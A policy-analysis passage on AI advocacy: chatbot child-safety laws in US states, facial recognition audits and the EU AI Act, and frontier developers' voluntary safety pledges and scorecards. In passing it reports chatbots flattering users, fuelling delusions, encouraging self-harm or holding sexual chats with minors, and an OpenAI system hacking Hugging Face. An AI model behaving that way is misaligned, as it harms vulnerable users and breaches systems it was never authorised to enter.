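State attorneys general can sue under consumer protection law and demand internal documents, and they do not need a bereaved family as a client. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children. Forty-four attorneys general then wrote to a dozen AI companies, warning that those that knowingly harmed children would answer for it. Meta had already deleted the passage after Reuters asked about it. It later trained its bots not to discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers.

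The attorneys general of California and Delaware had more leverage over OpenAI because the company wanted to restructure its business, which a non-profit controlled, and they supervise charities in the states where it is based and incorporated. In September 2025 they wrote to OpenAI about the deaths of young users, and California's Rob Bonta spoke of "serious concerns", according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*, an Associated Press story. The following month they allowed the restructuring after OpenAI made a series of commitments, including one to keep reducing risks to teenagers. This is the clearest concession any attorney general has won on this subject, and it came from power over a corporate transaction rather than from the law on chatbots.

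In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They called these outputs dark patterns, meaning designs that manipulate people into choices they would not otherwise make. State consumer law already forbids deceptive design, so the attorneys general were basing their demand on an existing rule. They asked for independent audits and testing before release, gave the companies until mid-January to commit, and warned that refusal might break existing law.

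The letters are not legally binding, but some officials have followed them with lawsuits. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, the day after Garcia's settlement became public. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer regulator, had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. Because the press, the families and the prosecutors were all pressuring the same companies in the same months, nobody can say how much effect the letters had on their own.

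### One bill signed, one vetoed

California's legislature passed two chatbot bills in 2025. SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, requires companion chatbot operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If a minor keeps chatting, operators must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and suggest a break. Operators must also take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from showing minors sexual material. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

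Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064, sponsored by Common Sense Media, went much further. It would have barred companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence or engage in sexual conversation. The attorney general could have sought $25,000 per violation, according to Newsday. The industry objected that the bill would take away useful tools such as AI tutors. Technology companies and their associations spent at least $2.5 million on lobbying in the first half of the session, according to an advocacy group cited in AM 920 The Answer's *California governor signs law to protect kids*.

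In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064, which he feared might lead to a total ban on chatbots for minors. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) quotes Bauer-Kahan's reply that educational and other safe uses would have stayed legal. Newsom's fear had some basis, since a developer can rarely show that a general-purpose chatbot will never give a bad answer.

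The outcome pleased few advocates. ArcaMax reported that Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight California had already withdrawn their support for SB 243. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, called the weakened law "basically a Nothing Burger".

Other states have also passed laws. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to remind users of any age that they are talking to a machine. Washington and Oregon passed their own laws in 2026. In Congress, the GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors, and the AI LEAD Act would define AI systems as products, which would settle the question Judge Conway left open. In late summer 2026, Padilla was still complaining of a federal "regulatory void". Some federal politicians also want to block the state laws.

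### Common Sense Media's deal with OpenAI

After the veto, Common Sense Media planned to bypass the governor by taking its demands to California's voters. OpenAI, whose lobbyists had opposed AB 1064, prepared a rival measure that largely repeated existing law. Each measure provided that the one with more votes would prevail, according to CalMatters (2026). On 9 January 2026 the two organizations announced a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Steyer said this made more sense than to "confuse voters with competing measures".

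The joint measure would have required companies to identify young users and restricted how minors could use companion chatbots. OpenAI planned to spend at least $10 million on it, according to a report republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. In return, Common Sense Media gave up its proposals to ban phones in schools and, more importantly, to give families a right to sue.

Other child-safety and technology groups objected to the measure's content and to the fact that two organisations had settled it in private. Their strongest objection was that it would be hard to change. LAist explains that once voters approved the measure, the legislature would need a two-thirds majority to amend it, so a company could lock in moderate rules before anyone knew what chatbots would be able to do. Some advocates suspected that OpenAI was trying to prevent an outright ban for under-16s.

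Common Sense Media had good reasons to make the deal. It had just lost to the industry in the governor's office, and would have had to outspend OpenAI in a statewide campaign. But it had given up the remedy that had influenced companies most. The two sponsors halted the measure in the first half of 2026, and the argument returned to the legislature. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) shared the critics' preference for the legislature, welcoming the subject's return to a forum where businesses could take part, but opposed the new bill unless lawmakers amended it.

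### Adam's Law

That bill, SB 1119, is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine. "What happened to Adam Raine is not an edge case; it is a warning," Bauer-Kahan said in a statement from the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks (2026). The bill built on the framework of the abandoned ballot measure and restored the right to sue.

Legislators then narrowed the bill. The version the Assembly committee analysed in July let children who suffered actual harm sue over any violation. It also required a company to tell the parent within 12 hours if a linked child's account showed a substantial risk of serious harm, including severe emotional harm. A few days before the final vote, legislators limited when families could sue. According to *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, the final text lets families sue over crisis referrals, alerts to parents, default settings and harmful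 outputs. It requires an alert when there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm or the company knows that a child has self-harmed.

Altman had tried to speak to Newsom the week before the vote, though a person familiar with the matter denied that the two spoke directly. Gizmodo found it unclear whether OpenAI had any part in the late changes. The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026.

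| | SB 243 | AB 1064 | Ballot measure | SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Signed, October 2025 | Vetoed, October 2025 | Halted, 2026 | Signed, September 2026 |
| Main rule | Suicide procedure, reminders, limits on sexual material | No companion chatbots for minors if they could foreseeably cause listed harms | Identify minors and restrict companion use | Risk assessments, time limits, parental alerts, independent audits |
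| Enforcement | Injured users can sue | Attorney general can seek $25,000 per violation | No right for families to sue | Prosecutors can sue, and families can over listed failures |

OpenAI supported the final bill, which subjected it to audits and liability but let teenagers keep using its product, and urged Newsom to sign it. Its letter to the governor praised lawmakers for recognising that AI "is not social media" and for keeping responsible uses of chatbot memory. The distinction was very valuable to the company because, on the same day, Newsom signed a law requiring social networks to remove features such as infinite scroll for under-16s or exclude those users, as Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

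The advocates who rejected the January deal got a better law through the legislature than Common Sense Media had negotiated. The negotiations may still have helped, because OpenAI had publicly endorsed age checks and parental controls by then and would have looked inconsistent if it had fought a bill that contained them. The industry's trade associations, which had made no such promise, were still asking for changes in July.

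### Two coalitions in one week

American parents turned to product liability partly because they had few other options. The United States is the only UN member that has not ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child. Campaigners elsewhere can hold governments to that treaty, and they did so in July 2026 at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva.

Just before the meeting, more than 100 organisations and experts, including Amnesty International and Save the Children, issued a joint statement coordinated by the British-based 5Rights Foundation. In *The inaugural Global Dialogue on AI Governance must deliver for children* (2026), they asked for "precertification", which would require companies to show that a system affecting children is safe and respects their rights before selling it. They also wanted governments to ban manipulative designs, in which they included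 humanlike chatbots, until companies could prove them safe. They argued that companies, not parents and children, should be responsible for managing these risks. In a related survey of more than 1,100 children in 49 countries, most respondents also held AI companies chiefly responsible for safety. However, the children's biggest worry was the spread of fake information, not chatbots, according to the foundation's *100 organisations call for mandatory safety testing of AI used by children*.

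On 7 July, UNICEF, France, Spain and others launched the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of Artificial Intelligence. Its members include governments, six UN bodies, civil society groups and technology companies, according to Global Issues' *New coalition puts children's rights at the centre of the AI age* (2026). They promise to exchange evidence, write practical guidance and give children a say in how AI is built. The French Foreign Ministry's *Launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection* (2026) lists 18 member states, which do not include the United States or China, where most leading developers are based.

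| | Joint statement | UN-launched coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Members | NGOs and experts | Governments, UN bodies, NGOs and companies |
| Main demand or promise | Proof of safety before sale | Shared evidence and guidance |
| Role of companies | Targets of regulation | Partners |
| If a company does nothing | It could not sell to children, once governments adopted the rule | No penalty |

In *Leaders recommit to protecting children's rights at first UN AI Summit*, the 5Rights Foundation called the governments' new commitments a "direct outcome" of its advocacy, while the French ministry traced the coalition to France's work as chair of the G7. Both have reasons to claim credit, but the foundation got much less than it had asked for. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "no child should be a guinea pig for unregulated AI" and proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge, but the pledge would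 be voluntary.

Some of the best evidence on the choice between the two approaches comes from companies. During the Dialogue, UNICEF held a private workshop with 27 experts, including representatives of 14 businesses, and published the main points in *From principles to practice* (2026). Participants said companies have too little incentive to test for child safety before release, because testing delays the launch and may create legal exposure. This supports the case for compulsory testing, since a company that tests voluntarily falls behind one that does not.

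They also said that fear of liability discourages companies from disclosing what they know. The lawsuits that pushed Character.AI and OpenAI to change their products may therefore make other firms more reluctant to look for problems or write them down. A legal duty to test and report, like the audits in Adam's Law, would reduce this reluctance because a company could no longer protect itself by not looking.

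The same participants also said there was little solid evidence on how AI affects children's development and relationships. If nobody yet knows what a safe companion looks like, requiring proof of safety through precertification amounts to a ban for some years, which is what Newsom feared from AB 1064. A ban may be reasonable for products that imitate a romantic partner, but it is much harder to defend for a general assistant that a 15-year-old uses for chemistry homework. Most children who confide in chatbots may well be using general assistants.

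On the five-stage scale, this campaign reached "adopted rule" in California, New York and a few other states, though many duties in California's newer law have not yet taken effect. It partly reached "changed behaviour", because Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors and OpenAI built a separate version of ChatGPT for them, but outsiders have little evidence of how many children get around the age checks. The 5Rights coalition has won a "declared position" from governments, but no government has adopted precertification.

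## Facial recognition and the EU AI Act: partial bans and later delays

Campaigners against facial recognition began with a table of error rates, which were easier to prove than the cause of a death, the issue parents suing over chatbots had to argue about. Less than two and a half years after the table was published, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had all limited sales of the technology to American police. In Europe, a larger coalition won some restrictions in the AI Act, but police obtained exceptions, and in 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's duties.

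### An audit that named companies

In 2017 Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. The programs came from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which sold its product as Face++. In two widely used sets of test photographs, 80 and 86 percent of the people were lighter-skinned, so a program could fail on darker-skinned people and still score well.

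*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru 2018) tested gender-classification programs on official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified their skin on a six-point scale, which the researchers reduced to "lighter" and "darker". The programs were right for 88 to 94 percent of the faces overall, but they misclassified 21 to 35 percent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. The pattern also held in the South African portraits alone, which were of consistent quality, so bad photographs could not fully explain it.

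The researchers sent the companies their results in December 2017, and published them with the companies' names in February 2018. That August Buolamwini and another researcher, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, ran the test again. They added Amazon and a small company, Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. Buolamwini and Raji (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, found large improvements at the three companies named in 2018:

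| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three companies had released new versions within seven months. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women when it repeated the test, but it counted only the answers its software gave with at least 99 percent confidence.

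The comparison suggests, but does not prove, that naming companies publicly leads them to improve. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may also have been improving, from a worse start. Amazon's later results are better evidence. The company disputed the second audit but also updated its software. When *Saving Face* (2020) tested several companies on photographs of celebrities, the gap between Amazon's best and worst groups was half a percentage point, compared with 19 points for Clarifai, which neither audit had named.

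*Saving Face* also found that Amazon and Microsoft still had large gaps on other tasks, which suggests that companies fix little beyond what auditors measure in public. Police use the software to identify people, not to guess their gender. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American government laboratory, tested 189 programs that check whether two photographs show the same person. Many of them wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones.

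Since the two audits, Microsoft has withdrawn its gender classifier, and researchers have run the same kind of test on newer products. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), for example, tests image generators from Google and OpenAI. Racial disparities have persisted in police software, however. In December 2025 the British government published tests of the program its police used to search a national database of photographs. At one setting, the program returned false matches in 0.04 percent of searches for white people, 4 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people.

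Campaigners who wanted a ban had a more awkward problem because companies could answer complaints about accuracy by making their systems more accurate. IBM tried to do this with a collection of faces from the photo site Flickr, whose users had never agreed to it. Rosert and Sauer warned campaigners against autonomous weapons about the same problem. European groups later based their case mainly on privacy and the freedom to protest, which perfectly accurate facial recognition would threaten even more.

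### Why three companies stopped in June 2020

Amazon had been under pressure for two years. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) revealed that Amazon was marketing Rekognition, its face-matching service, to police. The ACLU then ran photographs of every member of Congress through it and got 28 false matches with people who had been arrested. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used too low a confidence setting. Hundreds of employees signed a letter asking the company to stop selling the service to police, and shareholders brought the issue to a vote. San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019, and a few other cities followed.

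None of this changed Amazon's position. At its annual meeting on 27 May 2020, shareholders voted on several proposals about Rekognition and surveillance and rejected them all, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*. Two days earlier a Minneapolis police officer had murdered George Floyd, and protests were spreading across the country. IBM left the facial recognition market on 8 June, Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of Rekognition on 10 June, and Microsoft followed a day later.

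Both the campaign against facial recognition and the protests seem to explain why companies pulled back, since the campaign supplied the demand and the protests, which came just before, made it harder to refuse. Meyer (2020) reported in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance* that IBM's letter to Congress rejected the use of such technology for "mass surveillance, racial profiling, violations of basic human rights and freedoms". The protesters were angry about police violence, and that anger would not have pointed to a cloud software service if the audits and the ACLU had not already made the connection. The human rights group Access Now credited years of pressure from civil society and investors, and the Associated Press also mentioned the companies' own workers.

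Accepting the demand was also a fairly small concession. Police could still buy from specialists such as NEC and Clearview AI, which did not join the pause. Amazon said it hoped the year would give Congress time to write suitable rules (Fortune, 2020). Some advocacy groups called the pause a "public relations stunt" (Thorbecke, 2020, *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition*).

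### What became of the three limits

IBM's promise was the broadest and held up worst. In 2023 the company signed a £54.7 million contract with Britain's Home Office for a biometrics platform whose last stage is face matching for police. Wilding points out in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* that the platform would compare one photograph with a whole database, the type of system IBM had called the most likely to serve mass surveillance. IBM denied any conflict, saying that it had given up only "general purpose" facial recognition and that the platform could not process video of crowds.

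Amazon announced a moratorium on "police use" of Rekognition, its facial recognition service, but about two weeks later its terms of service limited the moratorium to comparing faces in criminal investigations, according to Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium*. In May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium "until further notice" without saying why, and Dastin (2021) noted that the law it had hoped for had not appeared. In 2024 it emerged that the FBI was using Rekognition to find objects such as weapons in images. Amazon said this did not break its promise, and the FBI would not say whether it could also use the face-matching functions. Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition* reports that Amazon denies a former employee's allegation, made in a British lawsuit, that it sold the service to police there.

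Microsoft has tightened its limits on facial recognition. The company had promised not to sell the technology to American police until a federal law governed it. In 2022 it announced that all customers would have to apply for access and that it would remove features that inferred sensitive attributes. By 2024, Biometric Update reported, Microsoft's rules barred police anywhere in the world from using the service to identify people in real time through body and dashboard cameras. Microsoft had already turned down one such request from a Californian police department.

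Congress still has not passed a law on facial recognition, and the federal government has become a heavy user of it. Immigration officers now scan faces to identify people and check their citizenship. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), people cannot refuse and the government keeps the data for 15 years. EPIC supports a bill to ban the practice. The promises Microsoft and Amazon wrote in response to the June 2020 debate would not stop it, because Microsoft's applies to state and local police and Amazon's to police departments.

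### From Reclaim Your Face to the AI Act

In late 2020, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups, and organisations in several countries launched Reclaim Your Face, a campaign for a legal ban on biometric mass surveillance in public places. They used a European Citizens' Initiative, a petition that the European Commission must answer if it gathers a million signatures, but theirs collected fewer than 100,000.

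The petition failed, but the campaign had more success with EU institutions. In 2021 the EU's data protection authorities called for a general ban on facial recognition in public places, and the European Parliament backed a ban on police use in a non-binding vote. The Commission's draft AI Act, published that April, already prohibited live identification by police, with exceptions. Many organisations that had never worked on camera surveillance then joined the campaign, because the Act also covered welfare, hiring and migration. By July 2023, when Parliament began the last round of talks with governments, about 150 groups had signed a common list of demands.

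In June 2023, the European Parliament voted for a full ban on live biometric identification in public places. National governments, with France among the most insistent, wanted exceptions for their police and got most of what they asked for in three days of talks that December.

| Demand | What the coalition asked for | What the Act contains | What police and border agencies obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
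| Ban on live biometric identification | No use in any public place, by authorities or companies | A ban on police use in public places | Exceptions for finding certain victims and missing people, stopping an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in listed serious crimes |
| Impact assessments | Every user of a high-risk system assesses its effect on people's rights, consults those affected and publishes the result | Public bodies and providers of public services must assess, as must banks and insurers for some uses. Nobody has to consult | Their entries go in a part of the EU register that the public cannot see, without a summary of the assessment |
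| Redress | Rights to complain, to get an explanation and to go to court, with NGOs able to act for victims | A right to complain to a regulator, and a right to an explanation of many decisions made with high-risk systems | Other laws may restrict the right to an explanation |

"High-risk" in the Act means systems used where mistakes can seriously affect people's lives, such as policing, hiring, credit and education.

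Police can use the exceptions to the live ban only if their country has passed a law allowing such use, which it can decline to do. They also need approval from a judge or an independent authority, though in an emergency they can request it within 24 hours of starting. The list of crimes that qualify includes terrorism, murder, organised robbery and environmental crime, and is shorter than the one in the Commission's draft.

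Still, the ban the coalition campaigned for hardest ended up close to what the Commission had proposed before the 150 groups assembled. The groups' influence is easier to see in provisions missing from the Commission's draft. The Act forbids building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, which was Clearview AI's business model. It also forbids inferring emotions at work and in schools, with medical and safety exceptions. The duty to assess effects on rights and the right to an explanation were also absent from the draft.

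Redress remained the weakest of the three. Anyone, including an NGO, can file a complaint, but the final Act omits Parliament's proposed right to take an inactive regulator to court. In 2025 the Commission also withdrew a separate directive that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance*, by the global civil society alliance CIVICUS, lists the broad exceptions for defence, law enforcement and migration among the Act's major loopholes.

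The largest gap is searches of recorded footage. The Act treats these as high-risk but legal, and requires official approval within 48 hours for many of them. Yet a recording from an hour ago reveals who attended a demonstration almost as well as a live feed. In March 2025, Hungary's parliament allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended banned Pride events, a minor offence that is not on the Act's list of serious crimes. The system is illegal under the Act if it counts as live, but may be legal if it counts as a later search. Rights groups argued that it worked fast enough to count as live. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law was still calling on the Commission to act in October 2025, eight months after the Act's ban took effect.

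### Drafting the code for general-purpose models

The Act leaves the details of its rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, to a code of practice. Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the law. Independent experts led the drafting from September 2024, with nearly a thousand participants, including companies, academics and NGOs.

According to the NGOs, developers had better access to the drafters than other participants did. Developers met the drafters in separate workshops, while everyone else sent written comments on long documents at short notice and attended large online meetings where few people could speak. There was a case for the separate workshops, since only the developers know how they test their models. But the code would also bind these companies, and it is hard to advise on how to apply a rule without also arguing about what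 it should require.

Many groups could not have used better access. In CIVICUS's worldwide survey, only 17 percent of responding organisations said they tried to influence how AI is developed, used or regulated. About another third said they would like to, but they mostly lacked money and technical staff.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) repeats the charge that each draft diluted the code until protections for human rights were optional. This is largely accurate. Large-scale discrimination was among the main risks in the first draft but had moved to an optional list by the third. The final code, published in July 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to assess four risks in every case: loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers must also consider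 risks to fundamental rights, but they largely decide whether such a risk is serious enough to pursue.

The groups that feared disasters did better than those that feared discrimination. Keck and Sikkink's theory would predict the opposite, since discrimination already has victims and the disasters are mostly hypothetical. The code's audience may explain this. Several large developers already tested for biological and cyber risks under their own policies, so those sections required little new. Most leading Western developers signed, but Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

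### The Digital Omnibus

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause. American technology companies and the Trump administration also wanted looser rules, and some EU governments were sympathetic. The Commission said at first that there would be no pause, but in November it proposed one in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus.

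The best argument for delay was that European standards bodies were late with the technical standards developers were supposed to follow, and a company can reasonably object to being fined for not meeting unfinished standards. But the Omnibus also postponed requirements that do not depend on those standards. Police can ask a judge to approve a face search, and a welfare office can assess how an AI system affects claimants, without an engineering standard.

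The Commission first wanted the duties to start once the standards were ready, with final deadlines in case they never were. Parliament and the governments preferred certainty and made those deadlines the fixed start dates, which gave everyone the longest delay the Commission had proposed. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would originally have applied.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
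|---|---|---|
| Used in areas such as policing, hiring, credit and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Built into regulated products such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The impact assessments that the coalition had won, and the approval rule for searches of recorded footage, will not apply until December 2027. Until then, only data protection law and national rules govern such searches. The delay did not affect the ban on live identification.

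Days before the Commission published the package, 127 organisations and trade unions signed an open letter opposing it as a whole, partly because a companion proposal would have loosened data protection law. They argued that the Commission was calling deregulation "simplification", and Birhane and colleagues likewise cite reports that the Commission had uncritically adopted the industry's demands. The coalition did not stop the delay, but it had more success with details. The Commission had also wanted to exempt companies from registering systems they had themselves judged not to be high-risk, which would have left outsiders unable to find and challenge those judgments. The governments restored the duty to register in their negotiating position. The same law contained the nudification ban, so MEPs who disliked the delays had a reason to vote for it.

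In 2023 the 150 groups were asking for more than the Commission had offered, but by 2025 they were defending what they had won. A coalition is badly placed to do this because it can rally members around a new right more easily than around a start date, while the companies only had to keep asking for delays.

On the five-stage scale, the American campaign reached "changed behaviour" at Microsoft and, more narrowly, at Amazon, while IBM's retreat was mostly a "declared position". Separately, the audits changed what several companies' software could do, and outsiders measured the change. In Europe, the coalition reached "adopted rule" with the partial ban on live identification, which has applied since February 2025. The EU also adopted a duty to assess effects on people's rights, but that duty does not apply yet.

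## Company pledges, summits and outside scorecards

The EU took years to write its rules for general-purpose models, and campaigners who feared that the most capable systems could cause a catastrophe did not want to wait. From 2023 they pressed frontier AI developers for promises, and groups concerned with discrimination, labour and privacy tried to broaden them. Companies have since signed many such promises and mostly kept the easier ones, such as publishing a safety policy, but several have dropped the most demanding, a promise to stop if a model became too dangerous.

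### Letters asking developers to stop

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but no laboratory paused. Elon Musk also signed, and launched xAI a few months later.

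Rights campaigners objected to the letter's framing. Timnit Gebru, who had worked on the 2018 audit of face software, and three colleagues replied that the letter focused on an imagined future while companies were already exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. The two groups still disagree and mostly run separate campaigns.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, which was easy to do because it required no specific action from them.

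The letters of 2025 were aimed at governments. In September three groups, including the French AI safety centre CeSIA, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly, backed by more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things no developer may do, with strong enforcement. They proposed building the agreement partly on the companies' voluntary commitments, so that the same rules would apply to every advanced developer. Less than a month before that deadline, governments have not reached such an agreement. In October 2025 FLI called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

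### Sixteen companies and the White House

The Biden administration responded to the alarm of 2023 with voluntary commitments. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023, eight more companies followed in September, and Apple joined in 2024. They promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models before release, to share information about risks, and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who steals them run it. They also promised to reward people who reported flaws, mark AI-generated content, publish what their models could and could not do, and support research on social risks and on problems such as climate change. The commitments were to last until regulations covered the same issues. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but not the commitments.

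The White House set up no system to monitor the companies' voluntary commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators that kept the original wording, then looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point only if its own documents, not leaks or press reports, showed that it had done what the indicator described.

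The average score was 54 percent. OpenAI came top with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17 percent, and eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its word. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish, and a company has good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. The commitment on weights also did not suit some signatories, which hardly develop models. The 54 percent is best read as the share of the pledge that outsiders could confirm, which is still poor for a promise meant to reassure the public. The scores also don't show whether companies acted because they had signed or would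 have done the same anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies should report, six months after signing a pledge, what they did about each point.

### The Seoul deadline

The next pledge was easier to check. In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments, hosts of the second international AI summit, persuaded sixteen companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Signatories included xAI, Mistral AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below it. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that point. This is the closest developers have come to granting the demand of March 2023, although each company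 could set its own thresholds.

The Midas Project, an American watchdog, set up a public tracker to compare each company's framework with what it had signed. By March 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had counted twelve developers with published frameworks. Two of them were not among the original sixteen signatories, so about six signatories, including Mistral AI and Samsung, had missed the deadline. xAI had published only a draft and promised a revised version within three months. When it had not published one by May, the Midas Project pointed this out and journalists reported it. xAI published the framework in August, which outsiders could identify as late only because the text had set a date.

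### Grades, and a retreat

Since 2024 FLI has also graded the companies in its AI Safety Index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* describes the July 2026 edition, in which seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. The reviewers relied mainly on public policies, research, press reports and company disclosures, and on a survey that five of the nine companies answered.

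Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral AI got failing grades. Every company scored lowest on "existential safety", which covers whether it could keep control of a much more capable system.

OpenAI has 83 percent on one scorecard and a C on another, but the two measure different things. Wang and colleagues checked whether a company had publicly done what it promised, while FLI's reviewers judged whether what it does is enough. A company can therefore do well on the first scorecard by keeping weak promises.

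The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had softened or dropped earlier promises to halt work on a model that came close to a defined level of danger, which they called "moving the goalposts". OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, lets the company relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company that stops alone loses business and may not make anyone safer. But every developer can reason the same way, so the promise is least reliable when high-risk systems are being released, which is when it would matter most.

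FLI is not a neutral examiner. It wrote the pause letter, and its reviewers included Russell and others who share its worries. Mistral AI objected that the index penalises open models, which customers can adapt and fit with their own controls, and said it is also risky for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone. The letter grades depend on the reviewers' views, but the finding about pause commitments depends on them much less, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a published policy.

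FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. Only the companies could confirm that, but more of them answer the survey now than when it began, which suggests that they care at least somewhat about their grades.

### Three new texts in ten weeks

Company leaders themselves began asking to slow down in 2026, most insistently Anthropic's Dario Amodei. The pressure grew after an OpenAI system hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The *New York Times* reported that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months earlier, which their bosses ignored, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

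On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Trump published as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, set internal controls, hire an outside auditor, and have a board committee review the results.

Meta wrote the first draft of the pledge. Mark Zuckerberg got the idea during a state dinner the week before, as Gold (2026) first reported in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) adds that he circulated a draft before the lunch at which the executives signed, that Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support for it, and that officials helped shape the text. Representatives of Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch but did not sign. None of these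 accounts mentions a campaign group taking part in the drafting.

The accord originally had no dates. The White House published some in early December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is to form a safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it should aim to hold a first board review. The auditors will start work a month before the standards are due, and each company writes its own standards. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, and nobody has announced a penalty for missing a date.

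The accord also does not define who may audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour, and that a firm that helped design a company's controls could then be paid to approve them. Desai runs a business that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter requirements, but the accord does leave this gap.

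On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the talks that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. A day after the signing, Stanciuc (2026) counted six governments and ten companies in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The differences between the two lists include Japan, Britain and the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

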